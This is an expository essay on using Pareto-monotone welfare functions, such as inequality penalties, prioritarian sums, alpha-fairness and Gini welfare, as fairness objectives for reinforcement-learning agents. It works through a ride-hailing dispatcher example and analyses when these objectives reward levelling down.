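# Pareto-monotone welfare functions as fairness objectives for learning agents

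## Returns, welfare functions and levelling down

A welfare function turns a list of how well each person fares into one number. It is Pareto-monotone if the number rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Economists and philosophers devised such functions to compare distributions of income or well-being. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high reward. Researchers in this field now use these functions as training objectives for agents whose actions affect several people, and most of the functions they choose also favour the worse off. They hope that such an agent will treat people more fairly than one that maximizes a plain total, and will never have a reason to hurt somebody merely to make things more equal. It is unclear whether Pareto monotonicity fully removes the worry about hurting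 people for equality's sake, and whether philosophers' objections to giving priority to the worse off also apply to these objectives.

### A dispatcher and its drivers

A ride-hailing company can use reinforcement learning to train the software that assigns trips to drivers, and the obvious reward is money. In one task in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024), the reward at each step is the total price of the orders served. This total does not show how earnings are divided among drivers, and some designers have tried to correct for that. For example, *LLM-ODDR* (2025) describes a dispatcher, built on a large language model, that gives preference to drivers with lower past earnings.

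A policy is the agent's rule for acting. Given the current state (where the drivers and riders are), it fixes the probability of each possible assignment. Over an episode, say one shift, each driver collects a stream of rewards, and the driver's return is the sum of that stream, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a driver who earns 4 in the first hour, nothing in the second and 4 in the third has a return of 4 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 7.24. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward at each step one entry per person, so the return is a list as well:

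G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

For two drivers, G = (1, 5) means that the first ended the shift with 1 and the second with 5.

Lists of returns like these have no single ranking. The first driver does better under (10, 0) than under (4, 4), but the second does worse, so telling an algorithm to "make the returns high" is not enough. To train, the algorithm needs one number that shows whether a change of policy was an improvement, and by how much. The sum of the returns is one such number, but Fan and colleagues use this same pair to show the problem with it, which is that it ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). Reweighting the sum does not solve the problem. They imagine a delivery company whose agent neglects certain locations. When the engineers raise the rewards for those locations, the agent neglects others instead. Any fixed weighted sum may leave somebody out, which explains the interest in welfare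 functions that are not weighted sums of this kind. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies such functions to the whole list of returns.

### The axioms

The usual conditions on a welfare function come from welfare economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) states them for lists of well-being levels. They also apply formally to lists of returns, whether or not a return measures anybody's well-being.

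Under **strong Pareto**, an outcome is better if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off, so (3, 5) beats (3, 4). Weak Pareto requires an improvement only when everyone gains, so (4, 5) must beat (3, 4), but (3, 5) and (3, 4) may tie. They do tie if the company scores a shift by its lowest return, which is 3 in both. "Pareto-monotone" without a qualifier means the strong version, which Fan and colleagues call monotonicity. A policy that maximizes a strongly monotone function is Pareto optimal, meaning that no available policy does better for one person without doing worse for another.

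**Anonymity** means that it doesn't matter which driver gets which return, so (2, 7) and (7, 2) are equally good. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ties this condition to the assumption that the people concerned have identical characteristics in every respect relevant to the problem. That assumption would be harder to defend if one of the drivers worked part-time.

Under the **Pigou–Dalton** axiom, moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them, so (4, 6) is better than (2, 8). The plain total fails this axiom because it is 10 in both cases. The axiom thus separates welfare functions that favour the worse off from those that don't. It covers only transfers in which the recipient gains everything the giver loses. It doesn't determine whether (3, 6) is better than (2, 8), where one person gives up 2 and the other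 receives only 1, and welfare functions that satisfy the axiom can rank such outcomes very differently.

**Separability** means that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the levels of people who fare the same in both. If (5, 5, 5) is better than (10, 3, 5), then (5, 5, 80) must also be better than (10, 3, 80), because the third driver's level is the same within each pair. A dispatcher with a separable objective can decide how two drivers should share the evening's trips without looking up what a third has earned.

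The first three conditions appear together in the reinforcement-learning literature. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* requires a fair welfare function to be symmetric, strictly increasing and strictly Schur-concave. Strict Schur-concavity means that the function rises with every Pigou–Dalton transfer. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the same three conditions as impartiality, efficiency and equity, and neither paper includes separability.

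### What the learner responds to

Axioms compare finished outcomes. A learner improves its policy in small steps, and what matters to a small step is the marginal weight of each person: how much the welfare function rises per unit of extra return to that person, or in calculus terms the partial derivative. Write wᵢ for the weight of driver i. If a small change of policy alters the returns by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, welfare changes by roughly

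w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

Suppose a new way of assigning airport trips would bring the first driver 2 more and the second driver 3 less. With weights of 1 and 1 the change comes to −1, and training moves away from it. With weights of 2 and 1 it comes to +1, and training adopts it. (The policy-gradient update, a standard training rule, amounts to following this sum uphill.)

A positive weight means that training will raise a driver's return wherever it can do so at nobody else's expense. If the weight is zero, the driver's return has no effect on the objective and may rise or collapse as a side effect of something else. A negative weight is worse, because the objective then increases when the driver earns less, even if the lost money goes to no one. Negative weights are easy to create by accident. For example, if the objective is the total return minus twice the gap between two drivers, an extra unit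 for the better-off driver adds 1 to the total and 1 to the gap, so that driver's weight is 1 − 2 = −1.

If the weights are positive everywhere, the function obeys strong Pareto. One negative weight anywhere is enough to break it.

### Levelling down

If the returns change from (1, 5) to (1, 1), the second driver loses 4, the first gains nothing, and the distribution becomes perfectly equal. This is levelling down, which makes a distribution more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Any welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto ranks (1, 1) below (1, 5). An objective that depends only on the minimum return scores both equally, because the minimum is 1 in each. The total minus twice the gap rises from 6 − 8 = −2 to 2 − 0 = 2, so an agent with that objective will level down if it finds a way. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Levelling Down Objection" for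 the complaint that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must think such a change is good in some respect.

Not every loss to the better off is levelling down. If the dispatcher moves trips from the second driver to the first, (1, 5) may become (3, 3), which is a Pigou–Dalton transfer. If it leaves those trips unassigned, the result is (1, 1), which is levelling down. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. When the stock of places, loans or appointments is fixed, helping one group necessarily takes something from another, and the paper counts leaving part of the stock unused as levelling down. It also proves that in its setting, where the harm to a group depends steadily on how many of its members the system selects, using the stock to reduce the greatest harm to any group ends in equality anyway.

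In the experiments of *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (2024), a greedy baseline dispatcher tended to level down, reaching a fair result by reducing the other drivers' utility towards that of the worst-off driver instead of raising the worst-off driver's utility.

### Evidence from classifiers and advertising

The fullest analysis of levelling down in machine learning concerns classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a loan or a follow-up scan. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argued that the standard methods for making classifiers fair routinely cause levelling down. These methods require a rate, such as recall (the share of true cases that the classifier identifies), to be equal across groups, and keep accuracy as high as that requirement allows. A group's rate corresponds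 to a driver's return in the dispatcher example.

Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Engineers can raise recall for Black patients by relabelling the least certain "low risk" cases as "high risk", but this also produces more false alarms. If a gap in recall remains when the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, the only way left to close it is to relabel some white patients from high risk to low, and a method that requires equal recall will do so. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patient.

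A classifier can satisfy equality by accepting everybody or by rejecting everybody, so accuracy determines the level at which the groups are equalised. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is to flip the doubtful cases in both groups, from rejection to acceptance in the worse-performing group and from acceptance to rejection in the better-performing one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is the optimal strategy for a well-calibrated classifier. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-performing group would mean overruling the classifier where it is more confident. Developers may never notice that the better-performing group has been made worse off, since they tend to report only the gap between the groups and not the two rates.

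When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the better-performing group's rate fell and the worse-performing group's rose. This is not levelling down in the strict sense, because one group gained; it resembles a move from (1, 5) to (3, 3). They reply, in effect, that (3, 5) was available and that moving from there to (3, 3) helps nobody. They support this with a test on the Adult dataset, where the task is predicting who earns more than $50,000. Instead of requiring equal rates, they set a minimum rate of positive decisions for each group. Women's rate rose to the level the equality rule had given them, while men's stayed the same. The argument is convincing for goods like accurate diagnosis, which one patient can have without taking it from another, but weaker for loans or jobs in fixed supply, where (3, 5) may not be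 achievable.

Later results are more varied. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data such as credit and income records. Across 256 pairings of method and task, the privileged group's rate of favourable decisions fell significantly in 52.0 per cent, while the unprivileged group's rose in 64.1 per cent and fell in 3.1 per cent. They call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with levelling down. But when they applied the strongest method to the unprivileged group alone, that group benefited and the privileged group lost nothing, which suggests that much of the privileged group's loss was avoidable.

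The results are worse for images. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared fairness methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven datasets. GapReg, which penalizes the gap between groups, left both groups worse off on five of them. So did GroupDRO, which trains on the loss of the worst-off group, an objective that harming a group cannot improve. Harm to every group therefore does not prove that the objective rewarded it, since models can also fail to learn what their designers intended. Randomly distorting the training images, with no fairness term, harmed neither group on any of the seven datasets.

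The clearest cases come from advertising. In a simulated ad platform in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a fairness rule lowered men's utility and left women's unchanged, which is almost exactly the change from (1, 5) to (1, 1). The effect disappeared when the platform had to show as many ads as before. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a live system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Meta built the system under a settlement with the US Department of Justice to bring the audience of housing ads closer to the mix of eligible users. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for one ad in each pair. The system reduced the disparity but also cut the number of people reached by 9.82 per cent on average. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad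 less. Six comparisons are few, and the paired ads ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the difference.

Theory suggests that the gap term itself can cause levelling down. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that, in a model of lending, giving more weight to the gap between two groups can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, while giving more weight to the worst-off group's loss never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

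### Three families of objective

Designers who want an agent to favour the worse off can choose from three main families of objective. The first subtracts an inequality penalty, such as the variance or a gap between returns, from the total or mean return. The second applies a concave function, a curve that flattens as it rises, to each return and adds up the results. This family includes alpha-fairness and, in effect, Nash welfare, which is the product of the returns. The third, generalized Gini welfare, sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with larger weights on the lower returns.

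An inequality penalty can give a well-off driver's return a negative marginal weight, whereas concave sums and generalized Gini welfare keep every marginal weight positive. The three also differ in what the weight depends on. Under a variance penalty, it depends on the driver's distance from the mean. In a concave sum, it depends only on the driver's own return, so these sums are separable. In generalized Gini welfare, it depends on the driver's rank, so a high return for a third driver can change how the other two should share their trips.

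## Subtracting a penalty for inequality

If n drivers have returns u₁, …, uₙ with mean μ, an objective with an inequality penalty has the form

W = μ − λ × (inequality),

where λ sets how much mean return one unit of inequality costs. Subtracting from the total works in the same way. The total minus twice the gap rewarded an agent for turning (1, 5) into (1, 1), but only because the coefficient was 2. If it had been one half, (1, 5) would have scored 6 − 2 = 4 and (1, 1) only 2. Most inequality penalties have a limit of this kind: below it they never reward levelling down, and above it they sometimes do.

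### Why designers like penalties

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, distinguish methods that build fairness into a single welfare function from methods that measure it separately and then combine it with total utility. With separate measures, a manager can see how much the fleet earns and how unequally those earnings are divided, and can decide how much total income to give up for a more equal division. Ogryczak (2005), in *Inequality Measures and Equitable Locations*, a study of where to place public facilities, says that such models appeal to decision makers because the trade-off is easy to analyse, even on a graph.

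A learning agent can also keep the two quantities separate. In Kumar and Yeoh's *DECAF* (2025), agents estimate the value of their possible actions and a central controller assigns the actions. One version trains two estimators, one for utility and one for the reduction in variance, and combines them only when it makes a decision. The operator can then change the balance between utility and fairness without retraining, and can check which of them contributed more to a particular assignment. Variance also takes little computation in such a system. Each agent's share of the change in variance depends only on its own accumulated utility and the average, so the controller only has to send out the average.

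Variance can also be computed when returns are zero or negative; the variance of (−3, 5), for example, is 16. The logarithm, which many designers use to compute Nash welfare, is undefined at zero and below. An untrained agent often acts more or less at random, and random actions can produce negative scores. In a taxi simulation in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026), a dispatcher that acted at random had a negative combined score for platform and drivers with fleets of 180 taxis or more.

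There is also a moral argument for penalties, since some people think that how a person fares relative to others matters in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Temkin holds that people have claims to an equal share of well-being, and that these claims depend on how well off others are. He calls this concern comparative fairness, and a separable welfare function cannot express it.

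Evidence suggests that many people care about their relative position. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* cites Clark and Oswald's study of roughly 10,000 people in Britain. Clark and Oswald estimated what someone with each person's characteristics would normally earn, and found that, other things being equal, people for whom this figure was higher were markedly less satisfied with their jobs. In a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, subjects ranked equal outcomes well above those in which another person earned more than they did. Many also disliked earning more than the other person, though less strongly.

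### The variance penalty

The variance is the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. If driver j earns slightly more, the mean rises by 1/n per unit and the variance changes by (2/n)(uⱼ − μ) per unit. (The shift in the mean has no further effect on the variance at this scale, because the distances above and below the mean cancel out.) The driver's marginal weight under mean minus λ times variance is therefore

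wⱼ = (1/n)(1 − 2λ(uⱼ − μ)).

The weight is 1/n for a driver whose return equals the mean, and it falls as the return rises. It turns negative once the return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is 5 when λ = 0.1. If three drivers earn (2, 2, 11), the mean is 5 and the third driver is 6 above it. The two poorer drivers each have a weight of about 0.53, as a designer concerned with fairness would want, but the third has a weight of about −0.07. The agent could therefore raise its score by lowering the third driver's return, for example by sending that driver on a short unpaid detour.

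A larger coefficient, λ = 1, makes the effect easy to see in whole distributions. The distribution (1, 1) has a mean of 1 and no variance, so it scores 1, while (1, 5) has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so it scores −1.

If returns have no upper limit, no positive λ is safe, because a driver can always get far enough ahead for the weight to turn negative. In practice a shift is finite and returns lie in some range from 0 to R. A driver is furthest above the mean when that driver earns R and everybody else earns nothing. The mean is then R/n and the excess is R(n − 1)/n. The weight stays non-negative even there if

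λ ≤ n / (2R(n − 1)).

For two drivers who can earn at most 10 each, the limit is 0.1. For a large fleet with the same maximum, it is close to 0.05.

This limit depends on the unit of measurement. If an engineer switches the reward from dollars to cents, returns grow by a factor of 100 and the variance by a factor of 10,000, so λ must shrink by a factor of 100 to have the same effect. Longer shifts or higher fares also raise R, so a penalty that was safe when the company introduced it can become unsafe even if λ stays the same.

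### Standard deviation and other measures of spread

The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance, and it has the same unit as the returns. The marginal weight under mean minus λ times standard deviation is

wⱼ = (1/n)(1 − λ(uⱼ − μ)/σ),

which is negative for every driver more than 1/λ standard deviations above the mean. If returns follow a bell curve, λ = 0.5 gives a negative weight to roughly the best-paid 2 per cent of drivers, and λ = 1 to roughly the best-paid 16 per cent.

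In a group of n people, nobody can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, a limit reached when one person is ahead and all the others are tied. The penalty is therefore safe for every distribution if λ is at most 1/√(n − 1), which is 1 for two drivers, one third for ten and about 0.03 for a thousand. A coefficient that was safe in a pilot with ten drivers may be far too large for a whole city, although the harm will be smaller if nobody is very far ahead.

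Ogryczak gives an example with ten outcomes that are better when they are smaller, such as clients' distances from a facility, so the penalty is added instead of subtracted. At the first location, nine clients are 10 kilometres away and one is 0 kilometres away, so the mean is 9, the standard deviation is 3, and their sum is 12. At the second, all ten clients are 10 kilometres away, so the sum is 10. Minimizing the sum therefore favours the second location, which is worse for one client and better for none. If the standard deviation is multiplied by one third, the two locations tie, as expected at the exact limit for ten people.

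Ogryczak's *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation* gives a more general test. It applies to measures of spread that are convex (blending two distributions never gives more spread than the average of the two), that double when all returns double, and that stay the same when everybody receives the same extra amount. With such a measure, the objective never rewards levelling down if every distribution scores at least as high as its own lowest return, which means that λ times the inequality is never larger than the gap between the mean and the lowest return.

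This condition is necessary. Suppose an unequal distribution has a lowest return of 1 and scores below 1. Levelling everybody down to 1 would remove the penalty and raise the score to 1. The condition is also sufficient. When a change makes some people better off and nobody worse off, the new score for measures of this kind is at least the old score plus the score of the list of everybody's gains, with zeros for those who gain nothing. That list cannot score below its lowest entry, which is zero or more, so the overall score cannot fall. The test does not cover the variance because the variance quadruples when all returns double.

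The table gives the largest safe λ for the mean minus each penalty. Ogryczak gives limits that hold for groups of any size: 0.5 for the mean absolute deviation, 1 for the downside semideviation and 1 for the mean absolute difference. The table's limits are exact for a given n and are somewhat higher.

| Penalty | Largest safe λ | Two people | 100 people | Responds to every Pigou–Dalton transfer? |
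|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, returns from 0 to R | n/(2R(n − 1)) | 1/R | 0.505/R | Yes |
| Standard deviation | 1/√(n − 1) | 1 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Highest return minus lowest | 1/n | 0.5 | 0.01 | No |
| Mean absolute deviation | n/(2(n − 1)) | 1 | 0.505 | No |
| Standard downside semideviation | √(n/(n − 1)) | 1.41 | 1.005 | No |
| Mean absolute difference (mean × Gini) | n/(n − 1) | 2 | 1.01 | Yes |

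At the limit, every penalty in the table except the variance makes the objective only weakly Pareto-monotone. If one driver is ahead and the rest are tied, the score does not change when the leader earns more. For two drivers, the mean minus one standard deviation is the lower of the two returns. Ogryczak lists the standard deviation as strongly consistent at its limit, which slightly overstates the result. Below the limit, the objective is strongly Pareto-monotone.

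The downside semideviation is computed like the standard deviation but counts only shortfalls below the mean. Its limit stays close to 1 however many people there are. When the best-paid driver earns one unit more, the mean rises by 1/n and each shortfall grows by 1/n, so the penalty grows by no more than the mean does. The drawback is that it is unaffected by transfers between two drivers who both stay above the mean.

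### Gini and Fehr–Schmidt penalties

The mean absolute difference is half the average gap between two drivers, over all ordered pairs, including each driver paired with themselves. Dividing it by the mean gives the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that economists use most. The mean times (1 − λ × Gini) therefore equals the mean minus λ times the mean absolute difference, and the second form also works when the mean is zero or negative.

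Sort the drivers from the lowest return to the highest. An extra unit for the driver at rank k widens the gaps to the k − 1 drivers below and narrows the gaps to the n − k drivers above. The marginal weight of that driver is

(1/n)(1 − λ(2k − n − 1)/n).

The weight falls steadily with rank but stays positive at the top rank as long as λ is below n/(n − 1). With λ = 1 and four drivers, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. For two drivers they are 3/4 and 1/4, so (1, 5) scores 2 and (1, 1) scores 1. Below the limit on λ, the penalized objective is therefore a rank-weighted sum in the generalized Gini family, and the size of the penalty matters more than the choice of family.

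Multiplying by the mean matters because the Gini coefficient alone is a relative measure, and relative measures can improve when everybody becomes worse off. Ogryczak reports Erkut's observation that as a facility moves further away from all its clients, their distances to it become more equal in relative terms. The distances approach perfect equality even though every client is served worse.

Fehr and Schmidt's model leads to the same penalty from a theory of what individuals want. In the model, a person's utility is their own payoff minus a loss for being behind others and a loss for being ahead of them. If a is the aversion to being behind and b the aversion to being ahead, person i has the utility

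Uᵢ = uᵢ − (a/(n − 1)) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead of i) − (b/(n − 1)) × (sum of the amounts by which i is ahead of others).

Adding up everyone's utility counts each gap twice, once with coefficient a for the person who is behind and once with coefficient b for the person who is ahead. The sum is therefore the total return minus (a + b)/(n − 1) times the sum of the gaps between all pairs. When the best-paid driver earns one unit more, the total return rises by 1 and n − 1 gaps widen by 1, so that driver's marginal weight is 1 − (a + b). If a + b is at most 1, the objective never falls when some drivers earn more and none earn less. If a + b is below 1, it is strongly Pareto-monotone.

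Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, smaller than 1 and no larger than a. They exclude b = 1 because a person with that value would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead, which they find very implausible. They see no reason to cap a, and they think experiments suggest that some people have values as high as 4. Someone with a = 4 would give up one dollar to take 1.25 dollars from a person who is ahead. If every driver had a = 4, the best-paid driver's weight in the summed objective would be −3 or lower. Summing plausible preferences can therefore produce an objective that strongly rewards cutting the highest return.

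Whether moving from (1, 5) to (1, 1) is levelling down depends on whether one counts returns or utility. Neither driver's return rises, but if a = 1, the first driver's utility rises from −3 to 1. A designer who defends a large penalty by citing this gain in utility needs evidence that the drivers mind being behind, and of how much they mind.

### An appendix claim that needs a bound

Tu and colleagues define a class of fairness measures by four conditions. Monotonicity requires that one list of returns score no lower than another if each of its returns is at least as high as the corresponding return in the other list. The measure must also be concave and anonymous, and the score of a list of equal returns must be their common value. In an appendix, they state that the mean minus c times a penalty meets all four conditions whenever the penalty is convex, symmetric and zero under perfect equality,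 and they put no upper bound on c.

The statement is false as it stands. The variance is convex, symmetric and zero under perfect equality, but with c = 1 it ranks (1, 5) below (1, 1), although no return in (1, 5) is lower. The standard deviation also has these three properties, and with c = 1 it breaks the condition for three or more people. The statement needs a bound on c, and for the variance it also needs a bound on the returns. The penalised mean in their summary of measures, the mean minus the mean times Gini, has a coefficient of 1 and satisfies the condition.

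Their main theorem does not seem to depend on the mistake. It shows that when the drivers are interchangeable, maximizing any measure in the class reduces to maximizing the platform's return plus the drivers' mean return, using policies that treat all drivers alike. This result does not require monotonicity. Under any policy, randomly shuffling the drivers' roles makes each driver's expected return equal to the old mean, and this cannot lower a concave measure that doesn't depend on which driver is which. In such a fleet, equalizing the drivers' expected returns does not lower their mean, so even an oversized penalty gives the agent no reason to level down. The size of the penalty starts to matter when drivers differ, for example because some live far from the airport.

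### When the dial is at 1

In both of their papers, Kumar and Yeoh use a weight β between 0 and 1 and maximize

(1 − β) × total + β × fairness,

with minus the variance as one of the fairness measures. At β = 1 the total drops out completely. With two drivers, (0, 0) and (100, 100) then both score 0, and (99, 100) scores −0.25, which is worse than nobody earning anything. Ogryczak, in *Bicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, makes the same point about minimizing inequality: giving no resources to anyone is perfectly equal.

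A driver's weight can turn negative even when β is below 1. The mix is equivalent to the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = β/(n(1 − β)), so λ grows without limit as β approaches 1. With ten drivers, a driver's weight turns negative when their return is more than 45 above the mean if β is 0.1, more than 5 above it if β is 0.5, and more than about 0.56 above it if β is 0.9. If returns can range from 0 to 20, β must be no higher than about 0.22 to guarantee that no driver's weight turns negative.

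Kumar and Yeoh prove that, with perfect estimates and an agent that looks only one step ahead, a large enough β always selects the fairest allocation, which they define as the one that reduces the variance most. Suppose two drivers have earned (1, 4) so far, and the only available order is worth 1 and only the second driver can reach it. Serving it would raise the variance from 2.25 to 4. With β = 0.5, the agent leaves the passenger waiting, which benefits neither driver.

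They also say that the system selects Pareto-efficient allocations as β varies. These allocations are Pareto-efficient with respect to total utility and fairness, but not necessarily with respect to the drivers' individual utilities. Ogryczak illustrates the difference with (0, 0) and (2, 8). The first has less inequality and the second has a higher mean, so neither beats the other on both criteria, yet both people are better off in the second. A designer can avoid this problem without giving up the two visible settings by keeping the fairness setting within the safe limit.

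### Moderate and strong egalitarians

Derek Parfit's distinction among egalitarians corresponds closely to these limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a pure egalitarian cares only about equality, and is indifferent between everybody being equally badly off and everybody being equally well off. Pluralist egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, but also that it is better if people are better off. They disagree about how much inequality counts. Moderate pluralists hold that levelling down always makes things worse on balance, whereas strong pluralists think it sometimes makes them better.

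An objective with a penalty below its limit ranks distributions as a moderate pluralist would, and one with a penalty above its limit ranks them as a strong pluralist would. The mix with β = 1 is pure egalitarianism. Strong pluralists need not see a negative marginal weight as a mistake, since they may believe that (1, 1) is better than (1, 5). But a designer should adopt that view deliberately, not because a coefficient of 1 looked like a natural default.

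With a variance penalty, the same λ may be moderate for short shifts and strong for long ones. With a standard-deviation penalty, hiring more drivers can turn a moderate λ into a strong one. There seems to be no moral reason why the length of a shift or the size of the fleet should decide whether levelling down can be an improvement. Designers who want a moderate penalty therefore have good reason to use the mean absolute difference, which stays moderate for any λ up to 1, whatever the number of drivers or the range of their returns.

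The correspondence concerns only rankings, which people can accept for different reasons. One designer may subtract the mean absolute difference because inequality seems bad in itself, while another may reach the same objective by giving more weight to the lower ranks. The designer's reason cannot be inferred from the form of the objective, because a decomposition theorem shows that a very wide range of welfare functions can be rewritten as a total minus some measure of inequality.

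## Summing concave transforms: prioritarianism, alpha-fairness and Nash welfare

A designer can also favour the worse off by adding up a concave function of each driver's return, which doesn't require measuring inequality. Philosophers call the moral view with this structure prioritarianism, and its most common one-parameter version is known in engineering as alpha-fairness.

### The priority view

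Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. He could move to the city, where the second child could have special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. The first child would gain more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Parfit sets the children's welfare levels at (20, 10) in the city and (25, 9) in the suburb. A utilitarian would choose the suburb because its total is higher, 34 against 30. Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the second child, and says choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision.

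Parfit points out that somebody could choose the city without caring about equality. On what he calls the Priority View, "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." The second child's gain of one unit, from 9 to 10, may then matter more than the first child's gain of five, from 20 to 25, even if the gap between the children doesn't matter. Parfit compares this to altitude, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived further down. Likewise, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because that person's absolute level is low, and it would matter just as much if nobody else were better off.

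Parfit's units measure benefits, and he stipulates that a person who rises from 99 to 100 benefits as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. An extra dollar, however, usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. So when a dispatcher's returns are in dollars, a utilitarian can accept a concave transform as readily as a prioritarian can, because it reflects how much good each dollar does.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues for giving extra weight to the worse off without appealing to equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he treats each person as having a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, one person gains exactly what the other loses, so the two claims differ only in how well off the claimants are. If that difference counts for anything, it must favour the worse-off person. A utilitarian will reply that the strength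 of a claim depends only on the size of the gain or loss.

### The formula and its axioms

A prioritarian ranks distributions by the sum

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. The marginal weight of driver i is the slope of g at uᵢ. The slope is always positive, which gives strong Pareto, and it falls as the return rises, which gives the Pigou–Dalton principle.

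The formula leaves open how much priority the worse off should have. With g(u) = √u, the city scores 4.47 + 3.16 = 7.63 in Nagel's case and the suburb scores 5 + 3 = 8, so a prioritarian using this g chooses the suburb, as a utilitarian would. With g(u) = −1/u, which is more concave, the city scores −0.150 and the suburb about −0.151, so the city narrowly wins. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, regard this flexibility as an advantage, because the choice of g can express any degree of priority between none and absolute.

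The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a ranking of distributions must come from a sum of this form if it satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, Pigou–Dalton, separability and continuity. Continuity means that if one distribution is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in everybody's level. Separability and continuity together produce a sum with one term per person. Anonymity makes the curve the same for everybody, strong Pareto makes it increasing, and Pigou–Dalton makes it concave. The result needs at least three people. With two, separability adds nothing to strong Pareto, and some rules that are not sums of this form also satisfy all five conditions, such as twice the lower return plus the higher one.

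Each condition has opponents. Utilitarians reject Pigou–Dalton, and strong pluralist egalitarians reject strong Pareto. Defenders of generalized Gini welfare and egalitarians such as Temkin reject separability. Anonymity is inappropriate where some people are entitled to larger shares.

Dropping continuity allows leximin, which compares the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the second worst-off if the worst-off tie, and so on. In the Encyclopedia's example, a man and a group of other people all have the same serious chronic illness, but he also has tension headaches, so he is slightly worse off than they are. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly more severe or cure the whole group of the illness. Leximin gives him the pill, however large the group is. A milder rule gives absolute priority only to people below some threshold, such as having their basic needs met.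 It has the same problem at the threshold, because no benefit to the people above it can outweigh a tiny loss to one person below it.

### Alpha-fairness and power means

Alpha-fairness fixes the shape of the curve and leaves one number, α, for the designer to choose:

g(u) = u^(1−α) / (1−α) if α ≠ 1, and g(u) = log u if α = 1.

The marginal weight is u^(−α). It is positive for every positive return and every α, so a designer has no safe limit to work out, as there was for the coefficient of a penalty. If α = 1, a driver with a return of 1 has five times the weight of a driver with a return of 5. If α = 2, the ratio is 25. (For α above 1, u^(1−α) falls as u rises, and dividing by the negative number 1 − α turns it the right way up.)

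A power mean gives the same ranking on a more readable scale. With p = 1 − α, it is

M = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

and at p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product. The power mean is in the same unit as the returns. It is the equally distributed equivalent, the single level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For two drivers who earn 1 and 5:

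| α | p | Power mean | Value for (1, 5) | Poorer driver's weight relative to the richer driver's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Ordinary mean (utilitarian) | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No common name | 2.62 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0 | Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 2.24 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.67 | 25 |
| Towards ∞ | Towards −∞ | Towards the minimum (maximin) | Towards 1 | Grows without limit |

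At one end of the table, α = 0, the curve is a straight line, so Pigou–Dalton fails. At the other end, in the limit of infinite α, only the lowest return counts, so strong Pareto fails. Every finite α still ranks (3, 5) above (3, 4). The ranking of any two distributions of positive returns therefore approaches leximin as α grows, even though the power mean approaches the minimum.

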